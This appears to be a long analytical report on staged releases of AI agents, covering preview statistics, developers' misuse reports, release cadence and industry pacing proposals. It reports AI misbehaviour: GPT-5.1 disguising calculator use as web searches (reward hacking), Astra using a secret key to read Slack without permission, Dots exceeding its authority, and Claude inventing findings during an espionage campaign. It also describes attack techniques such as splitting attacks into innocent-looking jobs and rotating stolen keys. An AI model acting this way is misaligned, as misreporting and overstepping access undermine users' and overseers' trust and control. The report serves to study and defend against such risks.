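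A developer can use the same calculation to interpret a preview in which a fault never appears. If the preview covered 30,000 tasks, the developer can be fairly confident that the fault occurs less than once in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault, it would need about three million tasks, or 100,000 users running 30 tasks each. If ten million people each ran 30 tasks after the full release, that fault would occur about 300 times. That might be tolerable if the agent orders the wrong shoe size, but not if it deletes an archive.

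These figures hold only if somebody notices the fault when it occurs. An attack that triggers a monitor is fairly easy to notice, but an agent that sets a medication reminder for the wrong day may leave no sign of the error. If users and monitors caught only one in ten occurrences of a one-in-10,000 fault, the chance of detecting it during the preview would fall from 95% to 26%.

The tasks also aren't fully independent. Suppose a fault affects only people with an unusual email program, who make up one user in 10,000. Thirty tasks from the same person then reveal no more about the fault than a single task would, and a preview of 1,000 people will probably include nobody affected. A developer is more likely to find faults like this by adding users than by having existing users run more tasks.

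Other faults appear only after long use. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks in the same simulated workplace and checked whether the agent exceeded its authority. It did so to a moderate degree in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but the trend is a concern for an agent that may work for the same person for months. A short preview could miss the problem even with many users.

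### Who is missing from a preview

The enthusiasts who paid for early access to Operator and Claude for Chrome differ from later users. Developers therefore learn less from these previews about a user who is in a hurry, has never heard of prompt injection and has ten years of unsorted email.

Company staff are an even narrower group. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on its own employees' coding tasks and treated the results mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

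Attackers have good reasons to wait for the wide release. Suppose one task in 100,000 leads an agent to a malicious page. A preview of 30,000 tasks would probably never reach it, while 300 million tasks after the wide release would bring the attacker about 3,000 visits. An attacker who attacks during the preview also gives the developer a chance to block the method before most potential victims start using the agent. A preview with no attacks may therefore mean only that nobody has tried yet.

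Attackers can arrive within days of a model's public release, as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports. During a preview, red teamers can partly stand in for these attackers, because they have an incentive to attack even when there are few victims. With its preview users' consent, a developer could also plant harmless test attacks on pages it controls and measure how many its monitor catches in real browsing.

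### What real use has revealed

In the clearest published example, real use exposed a new kind of fault after a general release, not during a preview. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The company called this "calculator hacking" and classified it as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn rewards in training. The behaviour was fairly harmless, but it misled users about what the model had done.

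There is less public evidence from agent previews. OpenAI says that ChatGPT agent built on the controls from Operator's preview, but its summary doesn't name a fault that Operator's users found. Anthropic's report on the November improvements to Claude for Chrome credits training, better classifiers and expert red teamers. It gives no example of an attack that a pilot user ran into, although finding such attacks was one of the pilot's main purposes.

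The companies may have found many attacks without disclosing them, since publishing an attack before fixing it would help other attackers. But they could describe the attacks after fixing them. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the preview and how much would have happened anyway in the laboratory.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can also use records of past conversations to look for faults before a new model reaches anyone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last response from a real conversation and has the new model write another. Software then searches the new responses for unwanted behaviour.

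OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details, and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. It tracked 20 types of unwanted behaviour and, for GPT-5.4, recorded its predictions in advance. Across all the releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred ten times in 100,000 messages, the forecast might be 15 or about seven. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

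The method predicted the direction of large changes particularly well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, another account of the research, reports that when a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI also found that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

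Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, so the replay can't damage anything. It tried this on 120,000 records of its staff's work with coding agents. At first, a model asked to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original record, the code and a database of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

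In the later simulation, Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol overall, but flags for searching for passwords and keys became more common. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it without permission to read Slack messages. A developer would hope to learn about this sort of specific fault before a preview.

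According to OpenAI, replaying old conversations can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It can still detect behaviour that a 1,000-user preview would probably miss. A bigger problem is that the conversations come from earlier products. Replaying Operator's tasks, for example, would have shown little about how people would use ChatGPT agent's terminal. A developer therefore still needs a preview for a new ability, and can then use the records to test later models.

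Estimating the risk of even rarer failures requires extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a harmful response, instead of only counting the harmful responses. A query that leads to a dangerous answer once in 5,000 attempts would almost certainly look safe if a tester tried it once, but its probability is still useful for forecasting. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

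If that worked equally well for agents, 30,000 preview tasks could support a forecast for 30 million. But the forecast would hold only if later users made similar requests, and attackers will look for unusual ones. It would also take a lot of computation, because estimating a small probability for an agent could mean running the same long task thousands of times.

Outside researchers usually can't check such forecasts against private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to check whether a developer's forecast was roughly right, at least for a chatbot. Auditing agents the same way would require a public collection of agent tasks, with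 records of the files and websites involved.

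## Evidence on whether staging reduces misuse

A developer can learn from monitoring and forecasts how often its agent goes wrong, but not whether a slow release caused less harm than a fast one would have.

### The comparison that would settle it

To show that staging reduces misuse, a study would have to compare two releases of the same model with the same safeguards, one staged and one open to everyone from the first day. It would have to track misuse well past general availability, because a criminal who waits two months for access and then does the same damage has only been delayed. It would also have to count harm done with other developers' models, since a blocked attacker may switch to one of them.

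Nobody seems to have published a study that measures whether staging reduces misuse. A developer releases each model only once, so nobody sees how much misuse would have followed the other kind of release.

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 offers a limited natural experiment. Access stopped and restarted on known dates, so Anthropic could check whether suspicious requests to its other models rose while Fable was unavailable. But Fable had been public for only three days, so few attackers could have come to depend on it, and the withdrawal lasted 18 days, which is a short time to count rare crimes.

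The remaining evidence is developers' own reports of misuse, official warnings about attacks, and records of what defenders did with early access. None of it directly measures the effect of staging, but it shows which access limits attackers got around and how.

### Espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

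The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the next step.

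Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its monitoring. It investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The company gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

A longer preview would probably only have delayed this campaign. Claude Code had been generally available for almost four months when Anthropic noticed the attack, and a patient intelligence service could have waited longer. Identity checks look more promising, because a verified-access program tests claims like the operators' cover story, though the operators could still have set up a real company to pass them. They had probably evaded one restriction already, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

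Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. A more accurate model would have saved them that work, which is a modest argument for keeping the best models away from unvetted users even when weaker ones are already public.

### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes only selected notable cases, so it doesn't measure how common misuse is. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

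In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had rated high-impact, at 4 and 5 on a six-point scale.

The last column of the table is a judgement about each case and does not come from the developers.

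| Operation | Scale | What is known of its duration | Access limit that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Ten-day investigation after detection | Proof that the users worked for a security firm |
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Several thefts, one affecting roughly 200 companies | About three weeks on one stolen key | Keys that expire within days |
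| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | A month on stolen keys | Keys that expire within days |
| Deceptive dating apps | At least 25,000 people | Two weeks of observed activity | Identity checks on high-volume customers |
| Russian front research centre | Several Latin American countries | Active by May 2026, exposed in October | Probably none |
| Iranian fake journalists | Seven personas, nearly 100 articles | Before and after the US–Iran war began in 2026 | Probably none |

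The two cases with stolen API keys show that a developer's choice of whom to approve can matter little. The thieves took the keys from legitimate Anthropic customers and ran their attacks at those customers' expense. The hacktivist rotated among several keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic's newer rule for vetted security users, under which keys expire within seven days, would have interrupted both campaigns, but a thief who still has access to a company's systems can steal the next key too.

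The dating apps show a different weakness, because a rule that reserves dangerous abilities for vetted users would not have covered them. The only ability involved was friendly conversation. The apps' operator used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas and told users that they were talking to people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude almost never refused.

Limiting capabilities would have done just as little against the influence campaigns. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Antoniuk adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local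 employees wrote much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing who ran it. The Iranian campaign placed articles under invented bylines (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026), a task any chatbot of the past few years could have helped with.

A developer may also learn about an operation from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. The station's requests looked like those of a local journalist, so neither a cap on users nor a better classifier would have made the tip unnecessary.

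### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise to attackers adopting agentic hacking frameworks, which give a model tools and let it run an attack step by step. Security testers had built these frameworks for their own work. The attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

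The FBI then warned on 5 December that such campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies attacked or the people responsible. The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving automated AI tools.

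The rise in attacks came after Anthropic had restricted Mythos and OpenAI had limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities. This doesn't show that restriction failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. If attacks had risen from 100 a month to 300, but would have risen to 500 with everyone able to use Mythos without safeguards, restriction would have prevented 200 attacks a month even though the total tripled.

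Another, more obvious cause of the increase is ARTEX, a hacking framework released in July as free, open-source software. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were abusing it within weeks. Better reporting may also account for part of the increase, because organisations that have read the warnings are more likely to recognise an AI-assisted attack. The FBI gave no count of incidents.

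Crediting restriction with keeping the rise small would be just as wrong. The warnings do show that attackers could do a great deal without the restricted models. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

### Fewer attackers with access

Staging could reduce misuse by limiting how many attackers can use a model, and the evidence that it does so is fairly good for the most restricted models. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It had caught seven Chinese AI laboratories trying to copy its models through distillation, but all of them targeted publicly available models, and it saw no such attempts against Mythos.

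One criminal group's stated aim was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into revealing its keys, then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

The record for Fable is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public had access to it on only about 65 of the 274 days that the report covers. If Anthropic's five main cyber cases had been spread randomly over that period, and every attacker had used Fable whenever it was available, there would be about a 26% chance that none of the five fell on those 65 days. Attackers might also have avoided Fable because it cost more, and Anthropic may not yet have found the most recent cases.

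Keeping attackers away from one model reduces harm only as far as they can't replace it. If a share *s* of them switch to a substitute, and each then does a fraction *h* of the damage they would have done with the restricted model, then:

reduction in harm = 1 − *sh*

If 80% of would-be misusers switch to a tool that is 70% as useful to them, restricting access prevents 44% of the harm. It prevents none if they all switch to something equally good.

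For the kind of attack that the NCSC described, *h* is probably close to 1, because a cheap open-weight model can find a forgotten password or an unprotected server well enough. Restriction should help more against attacks that need a new exploit for well-defended software, where the best models have had a clear lead. But the substitutes are fairly capable there too. Anthropic found that a group in China, including two undergraduates, had used publicly available Claude models to look for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

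Open-source software is the hardest substitute to control. ARTEX was no longer available on GitHub after 8 October. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), as relayed by ThreatRoundup, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The takedown didn't stop the tool from spreading, though it might have spread even faster had it stayed on GitHub.

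Resale weakens access limits by letting people use a model through someone else's approved account. Anthropic found that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts. Resellers serve many customers at once, so the number of approved accounts is a poor measure of how many people are using a model. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details. A criminal who buys from a reseller therefore can't be sure of getting the model they paid for, which makes resold access somewhat less useful than a legitimate account.

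The clearest case of displacement involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI laboratory. Its staff tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, so they gave up and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic saw that they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The safeguards worked for Fable, but some of the harm moved to a competitor. Anthropic could see this only because Zhipu also used Claude. When an attacker leaves for an open-weight model, the developer usually sees only that the account has gone quiet and can't tell whether the attacker gave up or switched models.

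OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Blocking a criminal's best model might therefore stop only one part of the operation, perhaps the search for new software flaws, while the phishing emails continue.

Restricting a model may have a longer-lasting benefit if it slows the arrival of substitutes that would make the restriction pointless. When a strong model is public, other laboratories can build better substitutes through distillation, which means training on its outputs. Anthropic points out that the original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Between May and July 2026, Alibaba alone collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude. A laboratory without access to Mythos can't copy it this way.

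### Earlier detection

Misuse should be easier to spot in a small group of users, since investigators can look at more of what each person does. That argument is sound for slow, repetitive abuse but less convincing for attacks by agents, which can finish before anyone has looked.

Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters thieves went from first access to bulk data theft within hours at one software company. At another, they turned a single stolen login token into full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detection after a day would have been far faster than in most of the published cases and would have protected later victims, but the first victim would already have lost its data. Only a safeguard that blocks actions as they happen could have prevented that loss.

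A preview can make the misuse of stolen keys easier to detect. If a developer has approved 200 organisations and knows what each one does, it should notice if a hospital's account starts scanning foreign ministries' networks. With millions of customers, it would know much less about what is normal for each. But the developer has to study its early users, and a cap on their number makes that possible without guaranteeing it.

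Substitution weakens both access restrictions and detection, but in different ways. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record for any developer to monitor. Switching between hosted models harms detection less if developers share what they know, as Anthropic did when it passed details of the dating-app operation to the other AI companies whose models the operation used. But if strict rules push attackers off hosted models, developers lose sight of them. That is a drawback of restriction, although it would be a poor reason to give criminals a better model.

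Detection can also help when the substitute is noisy. The NCSC says current hacking frameworks are easy to notice because they try so many things so quickly, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. The victim's own security team can detect a noisy attack regardless of which model the attacker used.

### More time to repair

Early access for defenders is the only part of staging that can still help if attackers switch to another model. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, attackers can no longer exploit it, whether they use Mythos, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

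Project Glasswing gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser using the model. Anthropic didn't let Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, search for flaws until September, so the first members had about a 21-week head start with a model of that strength. The head start was only partial, because anyone could already search for flaws with weaker Claude models, as the group in China did.

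Developers have fixed many flaws since then. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by November major vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had more than a thousand fixes in October alone. Defenders now have many AI tools, so these fixes can't all be credited to Glasswing. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting flaws, which is at least consistent with defenders having used their time well.

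The number of flaws repaired doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, because most flaws never attract an attack and an attacker may need only one to get in. Safety depends as much on how many flaws remain hidden as on how many were fixed, and nobody can directly observe how many remain. Fixing 271 serious flaws would make a product much safer if it had 300, but if it had 20,000, an attacker with a similar model would have little trouble finding another.

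A head start also has to last until most users have installed the fix. Suppose a project needs two weeks to find a flaw, three to confirm it, four to write and test a fix and eight to get most users to install it. That takes 17 weeks, so the 21 weeks before September would have been enough. The nine weeks between the first Glasswing access and the launch of Fable 5 would have been too short if Fable had launched without its cyber safeguards. Glasswing's members found flaws faster than people could check and fix them, so flaws at the back of the queue would have taken much longer than 17 weeks.

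Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic saw criminals use Claude to do this with newly published fixes. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute had built. A hospital that needs a month to test an update can't install it within hours. For such organisations, publishing many fixes may increase the danger for a while, even though leaving the flaws in place would be worse in the long run.

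The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited a different kind of weakness, such as passwords left in public code. Each organisation has to find its own, because Microsoft or Mozilla can't fix them for everyone, and thousands of small organisations never had any early access. So Glasswing may well have made widely used software safer without doing much about the attacks that were increasing.

### How a developer could test it

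Suppose a developer is about to let its personal agent send bulk email, which is useful to both clubs and fraudsters, but has enough computing power for only half of its eligible customers. It could hold a lottery instead of serving the highest-paying half first. The winners would get the ability on the first day and the rest after 60 days, and the developer would follow everyone for 180 days.

A count that stopped on day 60 would be almost meaningless, because the delayed group would not yet have had the ability to misuse. Following both groups for longer would show whether the delay had prevented misuse or only postponed it. The count should include misuse of the developer's other models, since some people might switch to those while waiting. Staff would review the same random share of sessions in both groups without knowing which group each session came from. Otherwise, they might find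 more misuse among the early users simply because they watched them more closely.

The lottery would have to select people or organisations rather than accounts, because an attacker with ten accounts, each with a 50% chance of early access, would have a 99.9% chance of getting it on at least one. The developer could link accounts by payment details and exclude any opened after it announced the trial. A fraudster in the delayed group could still buy access from someone in the early group. This would make staging look less effective than it would in a trial without resale, but the result would be closer to how staging works in practice.

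Serious misuse is rare, so the trial would have to be large. The table shows roughly how many accounts each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction at the usual 5% significance level.

| Accounts that seriously misuse the ability when they get it early | Accounts per group to detect a halving | Accounts per group to detect a fall of one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45,000 | 350,000 |
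| 1 in 10,000 | 450,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5 million | 35 million |

Companies with hundreds of millions of users could run even the larger versions. They could also count a more common event, such as a confirmed fraud attempt that a safeguard blocked, but a fall in blocked attempts doesn't guarantee an equal fall in successful ones.

A lottery by region would reduce leaks between the groups, but some people would still get around regional limits with VPNs, as the Russian operators did. It would also leave the developer with a few dozen countries to compare instead of millions of accounts, and those countries differ in language, wealth and policing. Criminals often attack people in other countries, so the harm might not occur in the countries that had access.

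Neither lottery could measure the benefit of learning from early users. When the developer fixes a fault that the early group found, everyone gets the fix, so the two groups end up equally safe. To measure this benefit, the developer would have to vary the length of the preview. It might take 40 minor permissions that it planned to release over a year, randomly assign half to a two-week preview and half to an eight-week one, and count how many in each group had a serious fault discovered after wide release. If the count were ten for the short previews and two for the long ones, that would be good evidence for longer previews. Ten against seven could easily be chance. Several developers could pool their results to detect smaller effects.

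The value of early access for defenders would be easier to test. Anthropic can't scan every open-source project at once, so it could set the order by lottery among projects of similar importance. Researchers could then compare how many severe flaws the projects scanned earlier and later had fixed by the time a similar model became public, and how many flaws attackers later exploited in each group. Urgent projects should skip the lottery, because leaving a known danger in place for an experiment would be hard to justify.

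Misuse mostly harms people who never agreed to take part in a trial. A developer should therefore randomise access only to abilities it has already judged safe enough to release to everyone, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial. The developer could not ethically give unvetted users a model that writes new exploits just to see what happened. The trials would thus provide the most evidence about moderate risks such as spam and fraud, and the least about the dangerous abilities that developers restrict most.

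## How fast releases follow one another

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model about every ten weeks. At that pace, an eight-week preview would have lasted for most of a model's time as its developer's newest. This would have made it hard for a developer to compare two-week previews with eight-week ones.

### The gaps between releases

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) dates the release of the first public Fable model to 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) gives only the month of Fable 5.1's release, but AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced the model on 1 September.

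| Release | Date | Days since the previous one | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | – | New model for about 50 organisations |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | New model |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 | Update |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 | Update |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | – | Update |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 | New model |
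| GPT-6.2 | November | 59–88 | Update |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | – | New model |
| Gemini 4 | By October 2026 | About 11 months | New model |

Some of these gaps were shorter in practice. The government's order made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, so customers had it for only about 65 days before its successor arrived. OpenAI began the public rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, about eight weeks before Astra. Google released smaller updates, such as Gemini 3.1, during its long gap between whole-number versions.

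The last column matters because each kind of release needs different checks. A new model needs the full set of tests. For an update, the developer can rerun the old tests and look for differences. A new product may keep the same model but change what that model can access, as Dots did when OpenAI launched them on Astra 26 days after releasing the model.

Version numbers don't reliably show whether a release is a new model or an upgrade. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as both on the same page. Counting only one product line understates the pace of releases. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, which followed Fable 5, was cheaper to run and better at many tasks. Including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic released five models in the 153 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, with an average of about 38 days between releases.

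### What fits into ten weeks

Only some safety work fits easily between two releases. The last row of the table below is the worked example from the discussion of early access for defenders, and the other rows are real cases.

| Job | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a filter | Operator's prompt-injection monitor | 1 day |
| Test a model from outside | Apollo Research's work on Astra | 3 days |
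| Investigate a detected attack | Espionage with Claude Code | 10 days |
| Make a classifier more precise | Fable 5's biology safeguards | About 2 months |
| Detect and report an agent's mistake | Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police | About 2 months |
| Notice an escape from an internal test | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | About 3 months |
| Find a software flaw, fix it and get users to update | Worked example | 17 weeks |

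Apollo's three days show how much time it had, which was too little for firm conclusions.

The developer also has to learn a lesson before it finishes training the next model if the lesson is to shape that training. This requires *L* ≤ *G* − *F*, where *L* is the time needed to learn the lesson, *G* is the gap between releases, and *F* is the time between the end of training and release. With a gap of 69 days and, as a guess, three weeks for final tests, the developer has 48 days. A fault that takes three months to notice would then influence only the model after next, released about four and a half months after the faulty one.

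In the meantime, the developer can add a filter. Much of what it has learned about attackers will carry over, but lessons about a model's own habits are less likely to. For example, what the first Dots users revealed about Astra's judgement may not have applied to the cheaper models that were doing some of the work by the time Plus subscribers joined.

Outside reports can also arrive too late to influence a launch. Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release after the research organisation METR reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). METR had published the report only four days earlier. Anthropic has since begun hosting evaluators with roughly the same access as its employees. This should help more than a longer wait before launch, because the evaluators can start work during training.

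Ten weeks is long enough to find a rare but obvious fault if enough people use the agent. Adding users can't reveal faults that develop slowly any sooner, however. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) lists swarms of agents, long tasks and memory as sources of problems that short tests tend to miss, and suggests lengthening the minimum testing period as models improve.

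### Small steps or slow ones

Developers call it "iterative deployment" when they release a series of versions and use what they learn from each to improve the next. Its main advantage is that each version differs only a little from the last, so users and defenders face fewer surprises and the developer can more easily trace a new fault to its cause. The developer can also fix mistakes sooner. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, with changes in response to complaints about price, data retention and over-strict safeguards.

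Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with over-strict safeguards and refined them later. That trade is reasonable when the first version blocks too much, but it would be much worse if that version blocked too little, because a later fix can't undo an attack.

The case for fewer releases is that each one takes testers' time, gives attackers something new to probe and puts pressure on rivals to respond. Businesses that build on a model also have to recheck their own products. A longer gap between releases would let more of the slow jobs in the table finish.

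However, if a developer's models keep improving at a steady rate, doubling the gap between releases from 69 to 138 days doubles the jump that the public sees with each one. The developer's staff would also have the stronger model for longer before its release, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that internal use has its own risks. Slower releases therefore work best when development slows too, or when vetted defenders get the model during the wait.

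Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the value of a delay depends on the work done during it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about dangerous agents. In his view, researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

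### Why restrictions lose their value

A developer that withholds an ability gains time only until someone else offers it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic itself released a public Mythos-class model less than three months after restricting the first one. In June, the company expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's Astra probably did so in about three.

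Falling costs further shorten the time a restriction stays useful. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $620 after 69 days, $280 after six months and $77 after a year. A criminal who can't afford to run today's best model for days may be able to afford an equally capable one next year. Once an open-weight model has that ability, its developer can't cut off the criminal's access by banning an account.

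Anthropic has also tried to slow the followers. According to Willison, it published its own position instead of signing an open letter on open-weight models that summer. It called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but not a ban on open weights.

Defenders benefit most from the time before rivals catch up if they get access early. Anthropic let individual security researchers apply for a Mythos model on 6 October, six months after the first Glasswing members got one. If rivals match Mythos Preview in December, the early end of Anthropic's estimate, those researchers will have had a head start of only about two months.

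### Competition and the letter on pacing

Two companies can each be tempted to release a model now, whatever the other does, even when both would benefit from two more months of tests. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it gives up two months of sales. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as in this position.

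Employees of those laboratories made the same point in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

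The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. It was about AI that speeds up AI research, which is only indirectly related to how often companies launch products. According to The Decoder, the letter said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, though the signatories disagreed about other things.

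Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It had also delayed Astra. Axios noted that companies across the industry had adopted the milder word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Amodei published the first essay on 12 September. He argued for slowing the improvement of AI models because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed starting with evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

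*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to all of them, had dissented two days earlier.

Public launches didn't slow down that autumn. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after the essay, and the gap between it and Fable 5.1 was 15 days shorter than the previous gap between releases. This didn't break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but it shows that a company can support pacing while releasing models more often.

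### Anthropic's four delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November. It proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking by itself, including delays at four points.

| What waits | Length | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Other research, and use of existing models |
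| Full internal use of one frontier model | Until further tests and stronger controls | Limited use and testing |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Research with older models |
| General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Development and sale of existing models |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay applies to a model Anthropic hasn't yet trained, so it can't postpone the launch of a finished one. The release pause affects models that are further along, and Amodei said it had already pushed back some launches.

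News reports often confused the training delay with the release pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to public release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) correctly describes a training delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the release pause.

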